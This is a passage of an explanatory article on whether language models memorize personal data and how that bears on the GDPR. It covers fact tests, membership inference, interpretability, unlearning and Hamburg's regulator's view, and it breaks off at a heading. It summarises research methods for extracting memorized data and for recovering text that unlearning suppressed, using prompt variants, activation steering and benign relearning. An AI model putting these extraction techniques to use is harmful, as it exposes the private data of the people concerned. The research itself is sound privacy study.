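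Yet a user who asked this model where Anna Lindner was born would be five times as likely to get Vienna as Graz. A top rank shows that her name makes the model more likely to give the true answer, but not that a user would receive it.

It also does not prove that the model learned the fact from a record about her. If most of the alternatives were towns in Brazil and Japan, an Austrian-sounding name might be enough to put Graz first, and scrambling the name removes only part of that clue. Staufer acknowledges that the false values are not equally difficult, and that a model may favour one because it fits the sentence better. The tester also has to know the true value beforehand, so the method can only check suspected facts, not list everything a model holds about someone.

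### Public figures and everyone else

Staufer ran the test on 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters. It covered 100 people with a large web presence and 100 with a small one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The facts were occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. In Llama 3.1 8B, the memorization rate was 38.8% for people with a large web presence and 22.4% for those with a small one.

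Model size had a less consistent effect. For the lesser-known people, the rate rose from 4.4% in Pythia 410M to 11.7% in Pythia 6.9B, then fell to 9.5% in Pythia 12B. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7%, below the much smaller 8B version. However, the average strength of the associations rose from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in Llama 70B. Staufer suggests that larger models may hold these facts more firmly rather than hold more of them. Training data probably matters too. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had memorized nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, which Staufer thinks may be because its training data was filtered or had duplicates removed.

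These rates depend heavily on how one counts. Staufer used a strict count, which the paper describes in one place as the share of phrasings that succeed and in another as a requirement that all eleven succeed. Under a more lenient count, where one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B exceeds 80%. Chance would account for at most about 11%, assuming each fact has one true value. Staufer argues that the lenient count may suit the GDPR better, because the law considers what someone could foreseeably retrieve. But as the Graz example shows, ranking the true value first among prepared alternatives is not the same as retrieving it.

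Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so these results reveal little about a private individual such as a schoolteacher. WikiMem also needs sentence probabilities, which commercial chatbots don't provide. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted WikiMem into LMP2, a tool that doesn't need them. LMP2 gives the chatbot sentences that stop two letters into the last word and asks it to complete the word. The two letters are either the first two of the true value or one of 20 random pairs. The tool measures how strongly the completions converge on one value.

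Staufer and Morehouse tried this on eight models with 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Completions generally converged more for the famous people. For those people, the large commercial models' precision was above 90% on gender, native language and date of birth, but often below 10% on net worth or step-parents. Convergence did not guarantee accuracy, since many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

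Staufer and colleagues report that 303 ordinary EU residents used the tool to see what GPT-4o would produce about them. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 features, including gender (94.4%), sexual orientation (82.9%), native language (77.8%) and eye colour (74.3%). Most of these are easy to guess, and average accuracy across all the features that people chose was 45%. The average was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among the rest, which suggests that the model inferred a good deal from names.

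Staufer and Morehouse reply that GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes, so it was not just giving the most common answer. However, the test supplies the first two letters of the true answer. The random letter pairs always include a vowel, so none of them would suggest "blue" as "bl" does. A comparison with "This person" should remove some of this help, but perhaps not all. Fewer than 3% of participants tested their phone number or a medical condition, the kinds of information they had most reason to worry about. The study therefore provides little evidence that GPT-4o holds records about private individuals, but it can't rule this out.

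### Recalling a fact or inferring it

A better way to identify recall is to keep the text the same and change only the name. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, did this with the names of 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. They wrote short texts about an ordinary person who shared a celebrity's name and who, for example, had just joined a choir. They then asked three current commercial models to label the person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. Some texts gave none of these details, so the correct label was "cannot determine". They also used the same texts with control names that shared the celebrity's first name or surname, differed from the celebrity's name by one letter, or were unrelated to it.

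When the text did not state the celebrity's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna gave one 17.0 percentage points more often with the celebrity's name than with an unrelated name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Of these unsupported labels, 98.6% were correct for the celebrity. Since the text was identical, the extra information must have come from the weights. Wang and Song report this effect for only one of the three models, although all three recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities when asked about them directly. A model can therefore hold facts about someone without using them in a particular task.

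A model can also infer facts about a person from text it is given, without having learned them in training. According to Staufer, Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. A model that connects a local word for a tram stop with a certain city holds information about the word and the city. It would make the same prediction about anyone who used the word, including someone who first went online after training ended. The model has no basis for the answer without the posts, so the answer is not evidence that the weights hold that person's location.

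Such predictions can still do harm. KC and colleagues point out that an inference about someone's health can count as specially protected data even if the model repeats no record. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts claims about a user into four kinds: those the user's own statements directly support, natural one-step inferences from those statements, stereotypes about a group or occupation, and fabrications.

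Some answers combine memorization with inference. A model might have memorized that Anna Lindner teaches at a school in Graz and infer from this that she is Austrian. In that case, only her workplace would be in the weights. To find this out, a tester would have to ask separately where she works, without mentioning the school in the prompt.

### False statements about real people

A false statement about someone can also be personal data, and it is harder to test for. An extraction test may find nothing, because the false claim may not appear in any training text. WikiMem doesn't help much either, since it tests for values already known to be true.

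A tester can instead check whether the false claim is stable and specific to one name. Models also answer "ambidextrous" for people who don't exist, so that answer is a default unrelated to the person. If the false murder accusation in noyb's Norwegian complaint came up repeatedly for that man's name, in varied phrasings, and never for similar names, that would be fairly good evidence that the weights link the name to the accusation. It would not show whether the link came from a false article, confusion with somebody else, or chance.

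Shared names make such testing particularly difficult. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave a choir singer the age of a film star with the same name, the age was wrong for the singer but correct for the star, so the model may have memorized a fact about the star.

Scoring can also mark a true answer as wrong. Staufer and Morehouse found that GPT-5 gave "Japan" as the residence of the artist Hokusai, which counted as wrong because the database had "Uraga", a place in Japan. Grok-3 named an earlier employer of the actress Ida Lupino than the one in the database. Before concluding that a model has invented something, a tester should check whether the answer is just vague or out of date.

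### Testing whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular document, not whether it holds a particular fact. The EDPB's 2024 opinion mentions it among the attacks that bear on anonymity. The strongest versions compare the model with reference models that are as similar as possible but did not train on the document. If the model gives the document a clearly higher probability than the reference models do, the tester infers that the model trained on it.

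Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy as AUC, the chance that it gives a random training document a higher score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. When accusing someone of using a particular document, the more important measure is the share of training documents the test catches when it wrongly flags at most 1% of unseen ones.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent results in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's main training, replacing a small part of the data with new documents. They chose these documents by pairing similar ones and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to include. The original model, which had seen the same data except for the replacements, was an almost ideal reference.

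Training on a document once raised its probability by more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. But the average difference was only about 0.03 bits per token, and it varied so much between documents that the AUC was 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test identified 3.8% of the training documents, and a refined version identified 8.8%. Without a reference model, the AUC was between about 0.52 and 0.57.

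Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of the documents a test flags can be false positives when few of the documents tested were in the training data. If one document in 500 was, more than 99% of those the basic test flags were not in the training data. If half were, 79% of the flags are correct.

Banaei and colleagues also show that large training runs are difficult to test because each document affects only a small part of the training, and later text partly overwrites its effect. Documents from early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Repetition makes detection much easier. For scientific papers, the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight, though the second figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Testing a collection of documents together also helps. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance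 of detecting that the model had trained on the chosen documents. This might help someone with many posts online, but only if they have comparable posts that the model hasn't seen and a very similar reference model.

Other studies also found the test weak under ordinary conditions. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. The best AUC was 0.699 for models trained once through a dataset of optimal size. When one model went through its data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best average AUC was 0.68. Some results changed by as much as 0.42 when the training and unseen texts differed in kind, so an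 apparently successful test may only have detected a difference in style or date. Luo and colleagues found that eight methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on texts containing email addresses.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that one leading method flags different records from run to run when its thresholds are very strict. A single positive result is therefore weak evidence against a developer.

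A test can correctly identify a text as training data without showing how much of it the model retained. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most strongly in one model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The test had detected a trace of each text in the weights, but such traces can be far too faint to reproduce the text.

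A correct negative result can also mislead. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a lightly reworded text can keep its sensitive content but no longer match the training data. The teacher might test her own web page and correctly learn that the developer never used it, even though the model had learned her date of birth from a copy in the club newsletter.

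## What do studies of a model's internals show about memorized data?

Extraction, tests for facts and membership inference all rely on a model's outputs and the probabilities behind them. With white-box access, researchers in a field called interpretability can also study what happens between the prompt and the output. In principle, this could show that the schoolteacher's date of birth is in the weights even if no prompt has brought it out.

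A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and they change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay the same once training ends. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately using thousands of small units called neurons.

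The simplest approach is to read the model's internal activity, for example by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the activity whether the model is reciting memorized text. If the probe succeeds, some part of the activity correlates with memorization, but that part may not help produce the text. Researchers can test whether it does with an intervention, in which they change one part of the activity or the weights, leave the rest alone and check whether the output changes. If the output changes, that part helps cause it.

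Even an intervention needs a comparison, because any large enough disturbance will disrupt a model. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID, phone number and email address. They used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into separate patterns called features, to look for features tied to each kind of data. Pushing the activity against the chosen feature made the true data clearly less probable in 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data. Researchers would usually count all 17 as successes. But Lee and colleagues also pushed equally hard in random directions, and required the chosen feature to have at least five times the effect. Only one of the 36 combinations passed. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random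 pushes suppressed patients' names more than the chosen feature did in all 50 test pairs.

### Locating and editing single facts

Research on where models keep facts began with short statements such as the location of a building. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt. In the first run, it completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one piece of activity from the first run. The effect of that piece is

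effect = P(Seattle | noise, one piece restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single piece in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Feedforward blocks accounted for most of that recovery.

Meng and colleagues then edited the weights, treating one weight matrix in a feedforward block as a lookup table. The key is the pattern of activity for "Space Needle", and the value is a pattern leading to "Seattle". Their method, ROME, calculates a change to the matrix that makes the key return a new value, such as one leading to "Paris", while changing the other entries as little as possible. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time.

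A successful edit shows that an operator can override a fact by changing a particular matrix, but it does not show that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J could produce correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that editors normally change, yet edits in those layers still worked. Edits worked almost equally well in every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

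A model may also store a fact in more than one place. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on invented film casts. They then ran the original models, swapping in the fine-tuned weights only while the model processed certain tokens. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Swapping in the weights at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while swapping them in everywhere else restored almost none. For some models and sentences, either position alone was enough. Blocking one of these routes to a fact may therefore leave the other open.

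### Starting and continuing a memorized passage

A passage of 50 tokens is harder to trace than a one-word answer because each token could have a different cause. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, continued perfectly. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the original, to find the token where recitation could either start or fail. They then looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside the model that reproduce most of a behaviour on their own.

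The circuit for starting a recitation had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, while one for continuing a recitation had only 14. When Lasy and colleagues disrupted the starting circuit after a recitation had begun, the model's accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to 12%. So the circuit that starts a recitation also helps to continue it, but circuits for continuing did poorly at controlling whether a recitation started.

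Stopping recitation was also easier than causing it. The researchers found the starting circuit using Wikipedia text, but disrupting it also cut accuracy on memorized computer code from 77.6% to 9.3%, and on general web text from 90.5% to 5.2%. When they used a circuit to push the model back onto memorized web text, accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 23.8%. They suggest that a small trigger controls when the model uses memorized text, while the text itself is spread more widely. This fits their results, but they tested only the trigger. They also doubted that 14 connections could be the whole mechanism for continuing a recitation. The circuits worked when the researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from carefully matched text, but mostly failed when they replaced it with zeros or averages.

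Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that disabling an even smaller part of a model can stop it from reproducing memorized text. For each of several Pythia models, they took 64 memorized passages and estimated how much each weight had contributed to learning them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, setting no more than about 0.002% of the weights to zero stopped it from reproducing any of the passages, and its predictions on other text changed little. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. However, they chose the weights using the same passages they tested on, and they say that the effects on other predictions remain unclear.

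The analysis also suggests why repetition matters so much. Training on other text kept weakening the model's memorization of heavily repeated passages, so the model needed repeated exposure to retain them. This interference was much weaker for passages that occurred five times or fewer, which may explain how a model can retain them after so few exposures.

### Telling recall from guesswork

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) asked whether a model's internal activity differs between text it recalls and text it could guess from the prompt, such as the next line of a numbered list. They ran 64-token passages through three Pythia models (2.8 to 12 billion parameters) and recorded the attention patterns, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. They then trained image-recognition networks to use these patterns to sort the passages into three groups: those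 the model had not memorized, those it could largely guess from the prompt, and the remaining passages it reproduced, which they call recalled.

The networks did this well, scoring 89.0 out of 100 on F1 even for the hardest group. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. An older scheme with four groups had an F1 score of only 64.7. Links between repeated phrases in the lower layers distinguished guessed passages, while links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers distinguished recalled ones.

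This could help distinguish recalled answers from correct guesses, but it is only a correlation. Dentan and colleagues did not change the attention patterns to see whether recall stopped. They also labelled passages "guessed" based on how much of the ending overlapped with the prompt, so the networks learned to recognise that overlap rather than independently confirmed guesses. A date of birth does not overlap with the prompt, so it would fall outside the "guessed" group even if the model had only picked a likely year.

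Dentan and colleagues also disagree with Eichin and colleagues about where recall happens. They attribute earlier findings about the lower layers largely to guessable material such as computer code. But Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive passages, and still found that memorization depended most on the lower layers. One team examined attention patterns and the other examined weights, so both could be partly right. Nobody could yet say which layer to search for a memorized passage.

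When a developer has saved copies of a model from earlier in training, a simpler check is to test whether a copy that hadn't yet seen a passage can already produce it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined passages that Pythia 6.9B recited although they seemed to be rare in its training data. Some had close variants elsewhere in the data. Others came out word for word from a copy of the model saved before it had seen them, so the model can't have memorized them from that text. More than half followed a template, and the prompt usually contained the parts that varied.

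### Does any part hold the record?

Some of these results suggest that memorized data has identifiable causes in the weights. The clearest example comes from Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They split the weight matrices of a model with 85 million parameters into simple components that each respond to one pattern of activity and produce another. They looked for the components behind two phrases that are very common in Python code, "import numpy as", which programmers follow with "np", and "import pandas as", followed by "pd".

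Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 components involved in these phrases, including some that mattered for only one of them. Removing the components specific to one phrase suppressed its completion and left nearly all other predictions unchanged. When they swapped the outputs of matching components, the model wrote "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas. A random disturbance is unlikely to produce such an exact swap, so this is strong evidence that the components carry the association. But each completion is very short, and the researchers call this a relatively easy case.

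Memorized text may instead be spread across components that also do general language work, so that no part of the model is a distinct record of it. Huang and colleagues make the main case for this. Starting from a saved copy of the language model Pythia 160M, they trained two versions further on the same data, except that one was also trained many times on a set of new passages. They then copied internal activity from the version that had memorized the passages into the other. Activity copied from a single place could make the other version produce the next one or two tokens of a memorized passage, but almost never four.

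The two versions shared much of their machinery. In most layers, more than half of the transplants that produced the next memorized token still worked when the receiving model used its own weights for that layer. That model could also predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens without any transplant. Even in the version that had memorized the passages, some tokens, such as a closing bracket after an opening one, depended on nearby grammar rather than on the prompt that triggered the recitation. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model rebuilds a passage token by token, partly from specific traces and partly from its general language ability. But they also found a few layers where the two versions differed more, and they think these layers probably hold memorized information.

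Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, also argue that memorization is widely distributed. They switched off attention heads that a model did not need for a standard language test. In GPT-2 XL, they switched off 729 of 1,200 heads, and the number of passages the model recited after a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, while its score on the language test improved slightly. In Pythia 6.9B, the number of recited passages fell from 20,000 to 3,500. When they used a different language test to choose the heads, they got a different set, and switching those off also reduced recitation substantially.

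Removing different sets of heads reduced recitation, which counts against a single location. But this is weak evidence about where the text is, because the researchers removed at least a quarter of the heads each time, and 61% in the GPT-2 XL example. They chose heads that the model could do without on a test, not heads with any known connection to memorized text. Removing the same number of GPT-2 XL's heads at random reduced recitation even further, to 330 passages, but ruined the model's predictions in general. A disturbance at one token can make the rest of a long recitation go wrong, so a large drop in recitation is fairly easy to produce.

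The evidence for local causes and the evidence for wide distribution conflict less than they seem to. A part can be necessary for reciting a text without containing it, just as a record player needs its needle to play any record. When Eichin and colleagues disabled a single attention head, it affected all the passages they tested, which suggests a shared mechanism more than a store of separate texts. Vigouroux and Sharkey probably found where a particular association is stored, but it was a tiny one. For whole passages, the evidence favours wide distribution, and none of these researchers isolated a component that holds a paragraph.

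A model can retain a text even when what it retains is spread widely across its weights. Huang and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their training included the new passages, and only the model trained on them could recite them. That training must have left something specific in the model's weights, even though no single part accounts for it. A JPEG's image data is separate from the program that decodes it, but in a language model the same weights contribute to both, so it is hard to say where the data end and the decoder begins. Developers who say that a model holds only general patterns may therefore be right that it has no separate record of a text, but they would be wrong to infer that it has kept nothing of that text.

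### Erasing data and suppressing it

Deleting memorized data from a model is difficult if nobody can find a separate record of them. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it no longer produces certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Such a method might erase the data, leaving the model with no more information about them than if it had never been trained on them. Or it might only suppress the data, which can look the same to a user because the usual prompts no longer produce them, but the information is still in the weights.

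Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, show how much the measured success of removing memorized text depends on the test. They worked with 634 passages that OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo series, reproduced exactly or nearly so. For each passage, they made about five changes to what individual neurons pass on to later layers. With greedy decoding, the edited model still reproduced 14.51% of the passages. When they allowed 21 outputs per passage, using several decoding methods, the figure rose to 24.45%. REVS, a rival method, did better under greedy decoding, at 12.62%, but worse under the wider test, at 32.02%.

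Allowing up to 20 changes per passage lowered the share of passages recovered in the wider test to 2.05%, but the edits also spoiled 53% of the model's previously correct predictions in other contexts that needed the same words. Damage can also build up over many edits, which would be a problem for a company that received thousands of deletion requests. After edits for 100 passages, even the five-change version predicted ordinary text much worse on average, although the amount varied enormously with the order of the edits. Hakimi and colleagues say their results show that the model reproduced less under the conditions they tested, not that the underlying information was removed.

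Changing the prompt can recover more of the text that unlearning methods were meant to remove. Huang and colleagues applied published unlearning methods to passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized, then tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, moving its start or end or replacing a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, they could recover 22% of the passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with the variants. A third method, which removes neurons, was more resistant to the variants but often made the model repeat itself.

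A tester with white-box access can also intervene in the unlearned model's activity. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity recovered facts about authors that unlearning had supposedly removed. The researchers derived the pattern from other authors, so it should not have supplied the missing facts. This is better evidence of suppression than a probe would be, because the model produced the information.

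### What relearning can reveal

Researchers can also look for leftover information by training the model a little more and checking whether the data return. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that the researchers had edited out of a test model came back after one training step on the secret itself. A probe also gave a perfect score on the edited model throughout. Training on a secret will teach it to any model, so the quick return alone doesn't show that the secret was still there. To interpret the result, a tester needs to know how long a comparable model takes to learn the secret for the first time.

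Training on other text avoids this problem, because that text can't supply the missing data. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, 50 steps of training on ordinary text from the same domain did not bring back the edited model's secret, whose probability stayed below 0.3%. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text brought back supposedly forgotten answers after three unlearning methods. The text's sentence structure mattered more than its topic. In one case, training on text about the same topic recovered nothing, but a few steps on sentences structured like the forgotten ones were enough to recover answers. An operator who applies unlearning to someone's data and later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could therefore bring the data back by accident.

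*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why erased knowledge can return, based on networks that had learned logical clauses. Erasing a clause often left the weights close to their earlier values, and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could restore it. As the clause returned, the weights tended to retrace the path they had taken during the erasure, which would be unlikely if they were drifting at random.

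Slow relearning does not prove erasure either, so the speed of relearning alone can't settle whether information is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on data without some of its rules. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more training the networks needed to produce the missing rules again. For the simplest level of the grammar, they needed more training than a network starting from random weights, because they first had to undo the fine-tuning's suppression of the rules.

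As in membership inference, the best comparison is with a closely matched reference model that never trained on the data. If the unlearned model is no more likely than the reference to produce the data, whatever the prompt, decoding method or further training, there is good reason to think the data are gone. Researchers can train such a reference for a small model, as Huang and colleagues did. For a large commercial model, they would have to repeat most of the training, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

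### Models and data outside these studies

Most of this research used models that are small or old by current standards. The circuits came from a model with 125 million parameters, and the numpy experiment used one with 85 million. The largest model studied was Pythia 12B, which is much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. Eichin and colleagues found that interference from other training text weakens as models grow, so the mechanisms may well differ in larger models.

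The researchers also started with passages that the model was already known to recite, and then looked for causes. Lists of such passages are not fully reliable. Eichin and colleagues could not get Pythia to recite 10% to 20% of the passages they took from a published list, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Nobody in these studies discovered an unknown text by examining a model's internals, and finding no circuit for a passage would not show that the passage is absent.

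Researchers have studied personal facts much less than verbatim text. Nief and colleagues studied facts about actors, and Lee and colleagues studied patients' details, but both teams invented the data and fine-tuned the models on it shortly before the tests. A schoolteacher's date of birth that appeared on a few web pages, among trillions of other training tokens, may leave a much fainter trace. A tester looking for it would need the date, access to the weights and a way to make the model produce the date or at least favour it over others. If the model did neither, these methods would have no effect to trace.

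## Do national data protection authorities accept that a model can store personal data?

In July 2024, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model cannot store personal data. Hamburg has since stopped applying this view. The EU's national authorities, acting together in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), now assess how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from a particular model. But companies and public bodies still use Hamburg's arguments, which vary in strength.

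### Hamburg's argument

HmbBfDI first distinguished the model from the chatbot built around it, which also includes filters, databases and web search. It accepted that a chatbot can process personal data, so its argument concerned only the model. Software splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller has lied.") into eight tokens: "M", "ia", " Mü", "ller", " hat", " gel", "ogen" and the full stop. No single token carries any information about Mia Müller, and the model uses the same tokens in unrelated words. After " gel", for example, it might add "ogen" to make "gelogen" (lied) or "b" to make "gelb" (yellow).

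According to HmbBfDI, training adds only numerical relationships between tokens. The model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller", as in the name Müller, than by "he", as in "Mühe" (effort). HmbBfDI regarded this as a pattern in the language, not as information about a woman called Müller. It argued that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations and loses the references to specific people. Nobody can rebuild the whole training set from a model, and the model produces each answer afresh instead of looking it up. HmbBfDI also rejected a comparison with encryption, because a key can restore all of an encrypted text and a model has no such key.

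The legal part of the argument relies on decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has treated IP addresses, vehicle identification numbers, exam answers and coded records of a web user's advertising choices as personal data. HmbBfDI concluded from these cases that information must have a direct, targeted link to a person to be personal data. It argued that tokens and the relationships between them have no such link, so the weights do not "relate to" anyone. On this reading, it makes no difference how easily someone could extract personal data from the model.

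HmbBfDI nevertheless discussed extraction, pointing out that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and that an attacker needs expertise, time and access to the training data to check the results. One research team had reported spending only $200, but HmbBfDI objected that this covered 25 million queries, not the researchers' work or the comparison of the output with nine terabytes of text. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI thought extraction attacks might be excluded on both grounds.

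HmbBfDI concluded that a company does not process personal data merely by storing a model on its own server. It said people have no right to access, correct or erase data in the model, but do have these rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In its view, developers need a legal basis to train or fine-tune a model on personal data, but another company can lawfully use a model even if its training broke the law. HmbBfDI also told operators to install filters against extraction, although it doubted that the extracted records would be personal data.

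Under these rules, the schoolteacher could require a chatbot's operator to deal with a wrong date of birth in its answers, but she would have no claim against someone who had only downloaded the weights.

### Problems with the argument

Tokens that carry no personal information individually can carry it in combination, just as letters can when they make up a personnel file. The lawyer David Rosenthal made a similar objection in a reply to Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, which VISCHER published with his analysis. He argued that the information comes from the combination of a model's parts, and that the authority had considered only the lists of numbers that represent tokens, leaving out the attention heads and feedforward blocks. A model also learns much more than which fragment usually follows " Mü". After a sentence that names a particular teacher, the most probable continuation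 could be her date of birth.

The claim that training keeps only general patterns is roughly right for most training text but wrong for some of it. Llama 3.1 70B has room for only a small fraction of the text it was trained on, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted a near-exact copy of a whole Harry Potter novel from it. That experiment came after HmbBfDI's paper, but the paper cited earlier ones that had extracted shorter passages. HmbBfDI's point that nobody can rebuild the entire training set is correct but irrelevant, because an archive that has lost nine-tenths of its files still holds personal data in the rest. The GDPR protects any information about a person, not only complete records, which also answers HmbBfDI's point about encryption.

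Nolte and colleagues argue that the format of information makes no legal difference. They also reply that a blurred photograph or a partly wrong description may still identify someone. Both points are sound, so weights are not outside the GDPR just because they are unreadable or unreliable, but this does not prove that any particular weights are covered.

Their evidence is an experiment with GPT-J. The model named Trump as president of the USA, and since the prompt didn't contain his name, it must have come from the weights. They treat their ability to edit this answer as further proof that the weights store it. The edit is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Hase and colleagues found that researchers can override a fact by changing layers where it does not seem to be stored. But the original answer is enough to refute HmbBfDI's claim, because the claim was about all language models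 and a single counterexample disproves it.

The experiment shows much less about private individuals. Nolte and colleagues chose a fact that everyone knows, to avoid exposing anyone, and say that their argument applies to any personal data. They are legally right, because the GDPR protects famous and obscure people alike. But models are far more likely to memorize facts that appear often in their training data, and few facts appear on the web as often as the name of the American president.

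HmbBfDI's requirement of a targeted link is hard to reconcile with the cases it cites. In one of them, the Court treated exam answers as personal data because they show what the candidate knows, even though an answer need not mention the candidate. Nolte and colleagues note that the Court also said the term potentially covers "all kinds of information". Experiments, such as Wang and Song's with celebrities' names, have also found links between names and facts in models. The developer may not have intended such links, but the GDPR's definition of personal data does not mention intention.

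HmbBfDI's argument that extraction can take too much effort to count is stronger. But some personal data can be extracted without any attack. Rosenthal got Donald Trump's date of birth from GPT-4o by asking for it. An answer can also sometimes be checked without the training data, since the teacher knows when she was born. Extraction may be illegal when people bypass an operator's safeguards, but someone who runs published weights on their own computer has no operator's filter to bypass.

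The evidence about private individuals is more favourable to HmbBfDI. Luo and colleagues recovered almost no email addresses once they excluded prompts that revealed half or more of the address. The study of 303 EU residents found little evidence that GPT-4o held records about them. These results make it less likely that a given model holds the teacher's date, but they do not show that HmbBfDI was right to claim that a model can't hold personal data.

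### The case for Hamburg's approach

The best argument for Hamburg's position is that the user often supplies the identity. To get the teacher's date of birth, someone has to type her name, and the model adds only the date. One could argue that the weights alone don't identify anyone, and that personal data arises only when someone combines them with a prompt.

This is right about some outputs. Nolte and colleagues accept that if a user asks a model to check the spelling of a CV, the output will contain personal data that was never in the model. Rosenthal gives the example of a program that combines random names and birthdays. Its output can be personal data if readers think it describes real people, even though the program contains no facts about anyone.

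The defence fails when the model adds a true fact that was not in the prompt. A clerk also has to enter a name to look someone up in a population register, but that does not make the register anonymous. The GDPR also covers pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only with additional information. Nolte and colleagues think a model can contain such data.

In his more cautious version of the defence, Rosenthal multiplies the probability that users will enter a suitable prompt by the probability that the answer comes from the model instead of being invented. He concludes that the result will normally be low for any given person. If each probability were 10%, the result would be 1%. But a model trained on much of the web is trained on data about a vast number of people. If the chance were 1% for each of 1,000 people, and these chances were independent, the probability that the model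 holds personal data about at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. His method is therefore more useful for deciding whether the teacher has a claim than for deciding whether the GDPR applies to a public chatbot's model at all.

Hamburg's approach also has a practical advantage, because an operator can add a filter to a chatbot but can't yet reliably erase a fact from a model. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out her date of birth may need only a filter. But the filter protects her only from that chatbot's users. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and under Hamburg's approach she would have no claim against the developer for distributing the weights.

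### The Cologne hearing

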